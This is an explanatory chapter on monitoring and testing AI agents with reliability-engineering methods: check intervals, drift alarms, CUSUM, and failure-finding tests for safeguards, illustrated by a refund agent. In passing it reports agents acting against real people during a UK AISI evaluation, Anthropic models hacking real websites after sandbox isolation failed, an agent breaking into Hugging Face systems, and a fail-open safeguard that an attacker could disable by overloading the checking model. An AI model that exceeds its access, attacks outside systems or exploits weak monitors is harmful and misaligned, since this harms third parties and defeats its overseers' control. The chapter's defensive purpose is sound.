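Ordinary software can have a wear-out period. In 1995, Huang, Kintala and colleagues proposed software rejuvenation, the planned restarting of programs that degrade as they run. A typical cause is a memory leak, in which a program keeps memory it no longer needs. If a server has 8,000 megabytes to spare and loses 100 every hour, it will run out after 80 hours. Restarting it every night, when few people are using it, briefly interrupts service but prevents a crash during busy hours.

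A server's memory leak meets all three of Nowlan and Heap's conditions for scheduled rework: the risk rises at a known age, most servers reach that age, and a restart recovers all the lost memory. A context reset, in which an agent starts again with only a short summary of its work, may meet none of them. Leaked memory is useless to the server, but an agent's context includes what it has learned about the task, and a reset may lose some of that.

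Suppose a task takes 200 steps. The agent's hazard is 0.1% per step for the first 50 steps after it starts with a fresh context and 1% per step after that. Each context reset has a 5% chance of losing something essential, such as a customer's correction or the fact that a payment has already gone out. For comparison, the last column is for an agent with a constant hazard of 0.5% per step.

| Policy | Success if the hazard rises | Success if the hazard is constant |
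|---|---|---|
| No reset | 21% | 37% |
| Reset every 50 steps | 70% | 31% |
| Reset every 10 steps | 31% | 14% |

Resetting every 50 steps helps a lot when the hazard rises during a run, but is a mistake when the hazard is constant. Even with a rising hazard, resetting too often loses most of the benefit. A scheduled reset is therefore justified when the operator's own tests show that failures rise at a fairly stable run length and the summary reliably preserves what the agent needs. The safest time to reset is at a natural break, such as the end of a customer's request. The refund agent can start each request with a fresh context and lose almost nothing, since it rarely needs anything from the previous customer.

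A checkpoint is a saved state to which an agent can return after a failure. Unlike a reset, it can be worthwhile even if the hazard is constant. If anyone can recognize a failure once the agent has finished, a task at the 27-hour horizon takes two attempts on average without checkpoints, or 54 hours of work measured in human time. Dividing the task into nine three-hour stages, with a reliable check after each, reduces the average to about 29 hours, because each stage succeeds 93% of the time and the agent repeats only those that fail.

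That saving assumes that failures happen by chance. On the third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, going back to a checkpoint would probably have led to the same failure, and the operator would do better to pass the task to a person after two or three attempts. The saving also depends on the checks, because if one misses the misread order number, the agent saves the error and returns to it after every later failure. A checkpoint also cannot reverse what the agent has already done outside its own records. An agent that goes back to a point before it issued a refund may issue it again unless each refund has a unique reference.

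## Choosing warning signals, checking intervals and alarm thresholds

When failures come at no predictable age, an operator can still prevent some of them by looking for signs that one is developing. Nowlan and Heap accept this kind of condition monitoring only if it meets three conditions:

- A check can detect reduced resistance to a particular failure.
- Engineers can define the potential failure explicitly, so that different inspectors would agree on whether it is present.
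- The P–F interval is reasonably consistent from one case to the next.

A fatigue crack in an aircraft wing can meet all three. Each flight bends the wing slightly, and after many flights a crack may start at a bolt hole and slowly lengthen. An inspector can measure the crack's length, which indicates how much strength the part has lost. The potential failure might be any crack longer than 5 millimeters. The UK government's RCM guide for military aircraft defines a crack's critical length as the length at which the part can no longer withstand 80% of its design ultimate load, the largest load designers require it to survive.

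Suppose such cracks start after 5,000 flights on one aircraft and 20,000 on another, but always take at least 2,000 flights to grow from 5 millimeters to the critical length. Inspecting every 500 flights gives mechanics about four chances to find each crack, even if they don't know when it will start. Replacing the part on both aircraft at 5,000 flights would also prevent the failure, but it would waste three-quarters of the part's life on the second aircraft.

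### How often to check

The US Naval Air Systems Command divides the P–F interval by the number of checks it wants to fit inside it, according to Reliabilityweb. For failures that threaten safety or the environment, its guidelines derive that number from an acceptable chance of missing the potential failure. If each check independently has a probability q of detecting the problem, the chance that n checks all miss it is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to the acceptable chance of a miss, a, gives:

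n = ln(a) / ln(1 − q)

Suppose a fault in the refund agent's policy search takes 14 days to grow from the first detectable sign to a functional failure, and each check has a 70% chance of detecting it. To miss no more than 1% of such faults, the shop needs four checks in those 14 days (3.8, rounded up), or one every 3.5 days.

If the shop checks every five days instead, either two or three checks fall within the 14 days, depending on when the fault starts. Three checks fit 80% of the time and two fit 20% of the time, so the chance of a miss is:

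0.8 × 0.3³ + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.040, or about 4%

| Time between checks | Checks within 14 days | Developing failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14 | Almost none |
| 3.5 days | 4 | 0.8% |
| 5 days | 2 or 3 | 4% |
| 7 days | 2 | 9% |
| 14 days | 1 | 30% |
| 30 days | 0 or 1 | 67% |
| 90 days | 0 or 1 | 89% |

These figures assume the shop can act as soon as it detects the fault. If a repair takes three days, only checks in the first 11 days come early enough, and checking every five days fails to prevent 8% of failures.

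The P–F interval also has to be consistent. If half the faults take 4 days to develop and half take 24, the average is still 14 days, but checks every 5 days miss 22% of all faults. Nearly all the missed faults are fast-developing ones. The shop should therefore schedule checks based on the short intervals in its records rather than the average.

The assumption most likely to fail for AI systems is that repeated checks detect faults independently. Suppose the shop's check is a fixed set of test requests, and 30% of faults affect kinds of request that are not in the set. A single check detects 70% of faults, but repeating it every day would never detect the other 30%. To detect those faults, the shop would have to add new kinds of test request or use a different signal.

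### When there is no time to react

If the P–F interval is one hour, a check every five days has less than a 1% chance of falling within it. The shop would need to check about every 21 minutes to keep misses near 4%, and to finish responding within minutes. If the agent misreads an account number and pays at once, the P–F interval is effectively zero, and no schedule of checks can prevent the loss.

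For such failures, the operator has to block the action, limit the agent's permissions or make the action reversible. A separate program can refuse any refund to an account other than the one that paid for the order. The shop can also remove the agent's access to payments above $200. Holding each refund for 24 hours before releasing the money creates a P–F interval, because a wrong decision becomes detectable a day before it causes a loss.

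Agents often fail too quickly for a person to step in. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that learn what healthy runs look like from their text, tool calls, errors and timing. Dubey tested them on 1,882 runs from another team's benchmark, 771 of which had failed. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of the first error, and only 7% continued for nine or more steps after it. The main monitor detected 51% of the failures in this longer group and none of those that ended within three steps. Overall, it detected about 5% of failures when set to raise false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, which is no better than flagging runs at random.

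Fixed checks did better than a statistical monitor in Dubey's own tests. One program recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the agent's tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failed runs and flagged none of 63 healthy ones. The statistical monitor caught 54% of the same failures and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms. These checks work well because a program can calculate the right answer from the tool results, which it cannot do when the agent has to judge whether a customer's excuse is reasonable.

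A check that runs before the agent delivers its answer also leaves time for a repair. Dubey returned each flagged run to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed, without giving it the correct value. This recovered 45% of the failures and raised the share of tasks completed from 52% to 73%. When the agent simply tried again, it recovered 16% of the failures.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, paused its highest-risk tests after its agents acted against real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. The pause lasted until it had restricted agents' internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs evaluations (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Restricting access is more dependable than monitoring against a fast failure, because it does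 not require anyone to notice the problem first.

### Which signals give warning

Whether a signal gives warning depends on how the operator defines failure. If a single wrong payment counts as a functional failure, an audit can find it only after it has happened. If functional failure means more than 5 wrong payments per 1,000 requests, an audit that finds a rise from 1 to 3 per 1,000 gives warning. The same audit can therefore protect against gradual decline but not against the first serious mistake.

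| Signal | What it can reveal | Warning or report of failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Requests differ from earlier ones | Warning of a possible cause, which may be harmless |
| Fixed test cases run daily | The model, prompt, tools or servers behave differently | Report of a fault, sometimes before it affects many users |
| Human overrides and complaints | People have noticed mistakes | Usually a report; an override may stop the harm |
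| Tool errors | A tool is slow or broken | Warning if the agent can still do its work |
| Confidence scores | The model finds its inputs unfamiliar | Sometimes a warning; none if the model is confidently wrong |
| Graded samples of output | The actual rate of mistakes | Report of each mistake; warning that a rate is nearing its limit |
| Monitors of reasoning or internal activity | An agent may be about to make a mistake or break a rule | Warning, often only a few steps ahead |

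### Input drift

Operators often monitor inputs because they don't yet know which outputs were correct. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that engineers use drift as a stand-in for performance when correct labels are missing.

One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). An engineer sorts old and new inputs into the same bins, such as product types, and adds up over the bins:

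PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If electronics grow from 10% to 40% of refund requests and clothing falls from 90% to 60%, the PSI is 0.54, well above the standard alarm threshold of 0.2. The alarm is useful here because the shop's small eligibility model is less accurate on electronics. But the PSI would be just as high if the model handled both equally well, and it could stay at zero under concept drift, such as a change in the returns period.

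Input drift often fails RCM's first condition, because a change in inputs does not necessarily reduce the model's resistance to failure. It easily meets the second, because an engineer can define the alarm exactly. The third requires a consistent delay between drift and a loss of accuracy, which an operator would have to establish from its own records.

A drift detector can also raise alarms when nothing has changed. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with income data. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm for two detectors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of old and new data.

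| Records per day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

Singh divided numerical data into ten bins, so a batch of 50 leaves about five records in each. Chance alone can change each bin's share of the records enough to trigger an alarm. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also did well when Singh added real drift, detecting the larger shifts in age on up to 90% of days. Its false-alarm counts are surprisingly low, because even a single test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. An operator should measure the false-alarm rate on its own stable data before relying on these figures.

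Few false alarms can also mean that a detector is insensitive. Another method in Singh's study, maximum mean discrepancy, raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly all the drift. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. On one dataset, the STUDD detector missed 96% of drift events and raised 30 false alarms, while the SCSD detector missed 2% but raised 1,650.

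Leest and colleagues note that failures often occur in a small part of the inputs, so averages can hide them. They also report that engineers often set alarm rules by individual judgment and record the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes. They recommend combining drift alarms with information about the wider system, such as software changes and error logs, so that engineers can tell which alarms need action.

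### Test cases, complaints and graded samples

A fixed set of test cases separates changes in the system from changes in its users. If the refund agent normally passes 97 of 100 test requests and today passes 85, the requests cannot be the cause because they have not changed. The test meets the first two conditions if the shop knows what score signals a problem, but it cannot detect a new kind of request. It gives advance warning of failure only if the score falls gradually or the shop runs the cases before customers use a changed system.

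The test cases also have to run through the whole product. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code: it changed the default reasoning effort, introduced a caching fault that dropped earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to make answers shorter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces users' complaints of worse answers to these changes. They did not affect the API through which other software calls the model, so a daily test through the API would have shown no decline.

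Users complained about Claude Code's quality for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The changes behind the complaints each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so users described very different symptoms.

A similar decline occurred in August and early September 2025, when three infrastructure faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users' complaints first looked like normal variation in performance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had taken too long to notice the problems. In both cases users' complaints reflected a real decline, but they came only after the failures had reached users.

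A fault that affects only some requests can stay hidden in the overall failure rate. If a fault raises the failure rate from 2% to 20% for 5% of refund requests, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.9%. In a daily audit of 200 requests, the shop would find about six failures on average instead of four, a difference too small to detect from one day's figures. If the shop audited the affected group separately, it would see a tenfold rise in its failure rate.

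Complaints also give a biased picture. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that users may not report problems if reporting takes too much effort or they do not know they can. A shop should therefore investigate when complaints rise, without taking a lack of complaints as evidence that the agent works.

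Overrides by clerks are more useful when a clerk reviews each payment before it goes out, because the override then prevents the harm and a rising override rate may show that the agent needs repair. The rate can also change because supervisors behave differently, as with disengagements in self-driving cars.

Graded samples measure mistakes most directly, because somebody compares each output with the correct answer, but they are slow. The shop may not know whether a return was eligible until the parcel arrives, and the clerks need time to review it. Detectors triggered by rising error also react only after a change has begun to do harm, as *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) points out. The delay is longest when the change is gradual.

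### Tool errors and confidence scores

Tool errors can meet all three conditions. Suppose the payment system begins to time out on 2% of calls instead of 0.1%. The agent can usually complete the refund by retrying, but each timeout raises the risk of a double payment. The shop can define the potential failure as a timeout rate above 1%, and it may be able to tell from its logs how long the payment system usually keeps working after the rate crosses that threshold.

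How soon a monitor detects a failing tool depends on how clear the signal is. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) simulated a tool whose degradation was hidden. While the tool was healthy, a warning signal appeared in 2% of observations. The monitor raised an alarm when the estimated probability that the tool had degraded reached 90%.

| Share of observations with a warning after the tool degrades | Average delay in observations |
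|---|---|
| 30% | 5.1 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.3 |
| 99% | 1.0 |

Collecting five observations may take a few seconds for a busy agent but most of a week for one that runs once a night. In the simulation, the tool was already degraded at the start of each run, so the results do not show how many false alarms the monitor would raise.

A tool can also return wrong information without an error message. Across nine sets of agent runs, Dubey's main monitor detected 17% to 100% of runs with repeated tool errors, but at most 20% of runs in which the agent received the wrong document. A simple program that checked whether each result had a form the tool could return was more precise. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of runs with corrupted results, nearly always within one step. But it cannot detect a plausible wrong number, such as a price of $45 instead of $54, without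 another source to compare it with.

Confidence scores estimate how likely a model's answer is to be correct. If the confidence of the shop's small eligibility model matches its accuracy on each kind of request, its average confidence will fall by about as much as its accuracy as electronics become more common. The drop in confidence gives the shop a good estimate of lost accuracy before it has any correct labels. *FMMO* (2026) combines such estimates with drift detection for models whose labels are late or missing.

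A model's confidence is less useful as a warning signal when the correct answers change. If the returns period becomes shorter, for example, the model may remain just as confident in answers that follow the old rule. Confidence may also add little to other signals. In four sets of agent runs, Dubey found that the monitor separated failures from healthy runs just as well without measures of how uncertain the model was about its words.

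### Monitors that read reasoning or internal activity

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can monitor that reasoning along with the actions. In *The cognitive companion* (2026), the monitoring model reviews an agent's recent steps at regular intervals and labels the agent as looping, drifting, stuck or on track. Reviewing every two steps adds 10% to 12% to the computation. Another version reads the agent's activations, which are the numbers inside its model as it works, and needs no extra model calls.

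In principle, these monitors can detect a problem before it affects the agent's actions. Dubey cites research in which monitors of internal activity predicted failure from the first round, much earlier than was possible from observable behavior. But an operator that rents a model through an API usually cannot see the model's activations. And a warning one or two steps ahead prevents harm only if a program can pause the agent automatically.

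A model that reads an agent's steps can also judge them poorly. Dubey used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to judge 161 cases. It detected 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases, whereas an earlier part of the study assumed 90% and 2%. The model caught all 21 cases in which an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted information. The statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted information in the same data, so using both covers more kinds of failure than using either alone. A stronger model may do better, but an operator would still need to measure its detection rate.

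UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is also becoming a less dependable signal. Operators should therefore treat visible reasoning as one source of evidence among several and test the monitor as they would any other safeguard.

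### How many false alarms to expect

An operator with many metrics will see frequent alarms even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the shop tracks 20 independent metrics each day, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one alarm on a healthy day is:

1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18, or 18%

The metrics would raise false alarms on more than five days a month. If a real problem starts once in 100 days and the metrics detect 80% of problems on the first day, only about 4% of the days with an alarm will mark the start of a real problem. Engineers who investigate about 24 false alarms for every real one may begin to ignore all alarms.

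The shop can lower the rate by dividing the total false-alarm chance it will accept among the metrics, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With a 0.05% false-alarm chance for each metric, the shop would see an alarm on only 1% of healthy days. However, the stricter threshold misses more faults. If a metric normally follows a bell curve and a fault raises it by three standard deviations, the original threshold detects the fault on 75% of days and the stricter one on 39%. Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the study's detailed results do not support this, because they show the same number of false alarms with and without it.

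Setting alarms on fewer metrics may work better than making the thresholds stricter. A metric should have a daily alarm only if it relates to a defined failure and somebody knows what to do when it changes. The shop can still record the other metrics and consult them when it investigates a problem. It can also set each alarm's threshold according to the harm a failure would cause, accepting more false alarms for data leaks than for slow replies.

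Metrics often move together, so their false alarms are not independent. A fault in the logging system might trigger ten alarms at once, followed by none for the rest of the month. The shop should count such a burst as one event. It can estimate the real false-alarm rate by replaying its alarm rules on several months of records from periods without known problems.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

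A daily threshold ignores what happened the day before, so it can miss a small rise that lasts for weeks. A sequential test combines evidence as it arrives and can raise an alarm at any time. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score:

new score = max(0, old score + today's result − k)

The constant k lies between the normal result and the result the operator wants to detect. A result above k raises the score and one below k lowers it, but never below zero. The operator investigates when the score passes a threshold h.

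Suppose the shop audits 200 closed refund requests a day. It normally finds an average of two wrong decisions and wants to know quickly if that doubles to four. It sets k at 3 and h at 5. In the example below, the average doubles on day 5.

| Day | Wrong decisions | Result minus 3 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
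| 6 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | +3 | 6, alarm |

No single day looks alarming, but four days of slightly high results raise the score above 5. The isolated high count on day 2 has no lasting effect because the low count on day 3 returns the score to zero.

If the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, this CUSUM detects a doubling in about six days on average and raises a false alarm about once in 410 healthy days. A rule that raises an alarm whenever the shop finds at least seven wrong decisions in one day takes nine days on average and raises a false alarm about once in 220 healthy days. CUSUM therefore detects this small, lasting rise sooner and raises fewer false alarms. If the average jumped from 2 to 20 wrong decisions a day, both rules would almost always detect it on the first day.

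Raising h to 8 would make false alarms rarer but delay detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off in monitoring language models. Late labels add to the delay at any threshold. If clerks need three days to grade each sample, the shop will learn of the doubling after about nine days, leaving five days of a 14-day P–F interval for repair.

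CUSUM counts observations rather than hours. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) contrasts it with moving averages in which an observation's weight halves after a fixed time. With a half-life of one hour, the average includes thousands of recent actions by an agent that acts every second, but almost nothing from the previous action of an agent that acts once a day. An operator who copies settings between agents should check how often each one acts. If the shop changes the number of requests it audits, it also has to adjust k.

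### What NIST found in practice

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories in NIST AI 800-4, a report published in March 2026. The last column gives a possible signal for the refund agent.

| Category | What the operator wants to know | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Wrong decisions in audited requests |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure | Payment timeouts |
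| Human factors | Whether people find the system clear and its output good | Overrides and complaints |
| Security | Whether it withstands attacks and misuse | Attempts to pay into unfamiliar accounts |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and other rules | Refusals that conflict with consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects benefit people | Wrongful refusals that fall mainly on one group of customers |

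The categories help an operator notice what it has left out, but each contains failures that develop at very different speeds, so the operator still has to choose a signal for each failure. For example, a data leak and an outdated legal notice might both be compliance failures, but the leak needs to be blocked, while the notice might need a monthly check.

Many organizations lack a baseline to compare those signals with. Without one, an operator that finds 3% of answers wrong cannot tell whether the system has deteriorated. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established how well a system performed at the start, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or repair.

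A baseline can also become invalid when the system changes. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs by one small language model, then used it on another with the same tasks and tools. The monitor performed about as well as chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model, it ranked a random failed run as more suspicious than a random healthy one 88.5% of the time. An operator that replaces a model should collect healthy runs from the new one before it trusts the old thresholds.

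Another obstacle is that correct labels are often late, costly or unavailable after deployment, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. For the refund agent, the shop could ask clerks to grade a small random sample quickly and wait for complete information on the rest. The quick grades give earlier warning, and comparing them with the final outcomes shows how often the clerks were wrong.

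The workshops left open how often to monitor. Participants asked whether the calendar, particular events or both should determine the frequency, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" RCM gives a partial answer. Apart from any legal duty to monitor, the frequency should depend on how quickly each failure develops, how reliably a check detects it and how long a repair takes.

An operator has to estimate the P–F interval from its own records. For each past failure, it can count the days from when the chosen signal first crossed its threshold to when the failure occurred. Suppose these intervals were 3, 6, 8, 9, 12, 14, 15, 18, 22 and 33 days. The average is 14 days, but a weekly check could miss the warnings before the two fastest failures. The operator should also count failures that had no warning and warnings that no failure followed, because counting only successful warnings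 would make the signal look better than it is.

Successful repairs make the interval harder to measure, because the shop no longer sees how long the failures would have taken to develop. It can compare the signal with records from before it began acting on alarms, or let minor faults continue in a test copy of the system that cannot make payments.

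## Testing safeguards that can fail unnoticed

Condition monitoring depends on a warning sign, and many safeguards give none. If the refund agent's misuse filter stops working, honest customers still get their refunds, and the filter's log stays empty, as it does on any day when nobody tries to cheat. RCM includes scheduled failure-finding tests for hidden failures like this, even if the hazard is constant, because testing lets operators find and fix a failure that could otherwise last until somebody needed the filter.

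Like the seized smoke fan, a missing safeguard causes harm only when it is needed, so it can be missing for a long time before anyone is hurt. In 2026 Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in which its models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration in another company's test environment left them connected, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* counts 141,006 runs with this access, including three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs, in which a model hacked real websites. Anthropic found the problem only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth incident, from January, came to light in August after a search of roughly 481 million transcripts.

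A short program could have tested for this before each run by trying to open an outside website, and canceled the run if the website opened.

### Hidden functions and how to test them

An AI deployment has many functions that nobody sees in normal operation. For the refund agent, the shop could test them as follows:

| Hidden function | How it can fail unnoticed | A safe test |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | It does not run on one group of requests | Send known scam messages from test accounts by every route, and confirm that the filter blocks and logs each one |
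| Permission check | It approves payments when the checking program crashes | Attempt a forbidden refund in a test copy, first normally and then with the checker switched off |
| Alerting | Alarms go to an employee who has left | Send a false alarm at a random hour and time the response |
| Logging | The log omits one tool or stops recording | Make a test refund and ask a colleague to reconstruct it from the log alone |
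| Shutdown | It stops new requests but not runs in progress | Stop a test copy in the middle of a task and check that no more payments go out |
| Rollback | The old version no longer works with current tools or data | Restore the previous version in a test copy and run the fixed test cases |
| Backup model | It refuses requests or handles them badly | Give it 1% of ordinary requests each week and grade the results |
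| Human reviewer | The clerk approves cases without reading them | Put known errors in the clerk's queue and block any that the clerk approves |

The employee on call should run the shutdown and rollback drills, because the engineer who wrote the instructions may be away in an emergency. The shutdown drill should also measure the time between the decision to stop the agent and its last payment. If the agent makes 20 payments a minute and a shutdown takes 15 minutes, it will make 300 more payments before it stops.

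A rollback restores an earlier model and prompt, but it may leave behind data that the newer version wrote. If the newer version saves its notes in a format that the older one cannot read, a rollback drill on an empty test copy will succeed even though a real rollback would fail. The drill should therefore use a recent copy of the live system's data.

A backup model needs to be tested on realistic work. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the company's response team first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, which refused requests containing real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model it ran on its own machines. A drill with records from an earlier attack would probably have revealed the refusals, though one with harmless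 sample files might not have.

### How long a failed safeguard stays down

Let λ be the safeguard's hazard per day and T the number of days between tests. If λT is small, the chance that the safeguard fails between two tests is about λT. The failure is about equally likely to begin at any time in that interval, so it lasts T/2 days on average before the next test finds it. The expected downtime per interval is therefore λT × T/2. Dividing by T gives the share of time the safeguard is down:

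share of time down ≈ λT/2

This formula assumes that the safeguard works at the start, that its hazard is constant, that every test detects any failure, and that repair is immediate. Multiplying the share by the number of demands gives how often a demand meets a failed safeguard. This also assumes that demands are no more likely when the safeguard is down.

Suppose the filter fails silently once in 400 days on average and faces ten serious attempts at fraud a year:

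| Days between tests | Share of time down | Attempts per year that meet a failed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125% | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.875% | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.75% | 0.375 |
| 90 | 11.25% | 1.1 |

If the shop tests the filter monthly, about one attempt gets through every 2.7 years, compared with about one every 11 years if it tests weekly. If the shop never tests the filter, there is a 60% chance that the filter will have failed by the end of the first year.

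The approximation is too high for long intervals. With yearly tests, it gives 46%, while the exact formula, 1 − (1 − exp(−λT))/(λT), gives 34%.

The shop can also use the formula to choose a test interval. To keep the filter's downtime to 1%, it needs a test every 2 × 0.01 × 400 = 8 days. But it has to estimate λ from its own test results. Even if 24 monthly tests find no failures, λ could still plausibly be as high as one failure in 240 days, which would mean 6% downtime with monthly testing.

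### Tests that miss some failures

Tests that miss failures at random have a limited effect on average downtime, because the next test may detect what the last one missed. If each monthly test has an 80% chance of detecting a given failure, average downtime rises from 3.75% to 5.6%. Weekly tests with the same detection rate would reduce it to 1.3%.

The damage is greater if, like a fixed set of test requests, the test can never detect certain failures. Suppose the monthly test covers 80% of the filter's failures, and only a yearly audit can find the rest:

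share of time down ≈ 0.8 × (30/400)/2 + 0.2 × (365/400)/2 = 3.0% + 9.1% = 12.1%

Testing weekly instead of monthly reduces this only to 9.8%, so adding the missing cases would help more.

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat customers could set a policy to stop the chatbot from processing emails labeled confidential, but a code error let it use those in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that other folders appeared to be unaffected. Customers reported the fault on January 21, 2026, and Microsoft's advisory is dated February 3. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the company has deployed a fix. An administrator who tested the policy only with a confidential email in the inbox would have concluded that it worked, so a complete test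 needs a labeled email in every folder.

Some safeguards stop working when something they depend on fails. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines an optional safeguard in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The program allows the action if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails, which engineers call failing open. Two later safeguards would block the action if they received an error, but they receive an ordinary approval instead.

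A safeguard that fails open allows actions through when the checking model does not reply. Sending a forbidden action while the model is answering normally would not reveal this fault, so the test has to include a missing reply. Failing open can also undermine the assumption that forbidden actions arrive independently of the safeguard's failures, because an attacker who can overload the checking model can disable the safeguard during the attack.

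Test results can also depend on how requests reach the system. In October 2026, Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, as were one in three of Claude's. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the research used its API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

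This exchange does not show that any safeguard was off. Similar answers could mean that the same safeguards ran on both routes, or that the safeguards made little difference to questions about voting. Anthropic could settle this by sending the same questions through both routes and recording which safeguards ran on each. The shop should likewise test its filter through the website, the phone app and any connection it offers to other companies.

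### One cause that disables several safeguards

One published case of a hidden failure involves Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversations reached a reviewer.

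Tests of the public service could not have found this failure. The λT/2 formula would not have described it either, because the filters had been off on those platforms since Anthropic first deployed models there. An operator therefore has to test a safeguard on every route when it is installed, before relying on scheduled tests.

Shared causes also make backup safeguards less valuable. Suppose the shop has two filters that each fail once in 400 days, and it tests both every 30 days. If their failures were independent and the test dates unrelated, both would be down at the same time about 0.14% of the time. If one failure in ten disables both filters, those shared failures alone keep both down 0.375% of the time. The shop can halve the 0.375% by testing the filters 15 days apart and checking both whenever it finds that either has failed.

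Several AI checkers may share a blind spot even when all of them are running. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) models this by assuming that checkers sometimes miss an error together and otherwise miss errors independently. If each of three checkers misses 10% of errors, all three will miss 0.1% if they are independent. If they act as one on 20% of cases, all three will miss:

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.10³ = 0.0208, or about 2.1%

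Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to measure how often AI reviewers miss the same ones. The best reviewer found 71 and the worst 30, while all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Combining reviewers helped, but the study did not count false alarms, and planted errors may differ from real ones. The shop should include omissions in its own tests, such as a refund decision that leaves out the order lookup.

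When an operator finds a failed safeguard, it also has to learn what happened while the safeguard was down. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends that, if a model has caused losses while its safeguards were inadequate, the operator stop it, audit everything it did in that period, repair the harm, and validate the safeguards before restarting it. Anthropic had a model screen every message people had sent through the affected platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from other deliberate attempts to test the models' defenses, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

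In February 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said that other similar failures were now more likely to exist. With a dated record of successful tests, an operator investigating a fault only has to search back to the last test that would have detected it.

### Testing human reviewers

Many operators rely on a person as the last safeguard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites MAP, a study of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. A reviewer who has stopped looking closely still completes the reviews, so the number of completed reviews does not reveal the failure.

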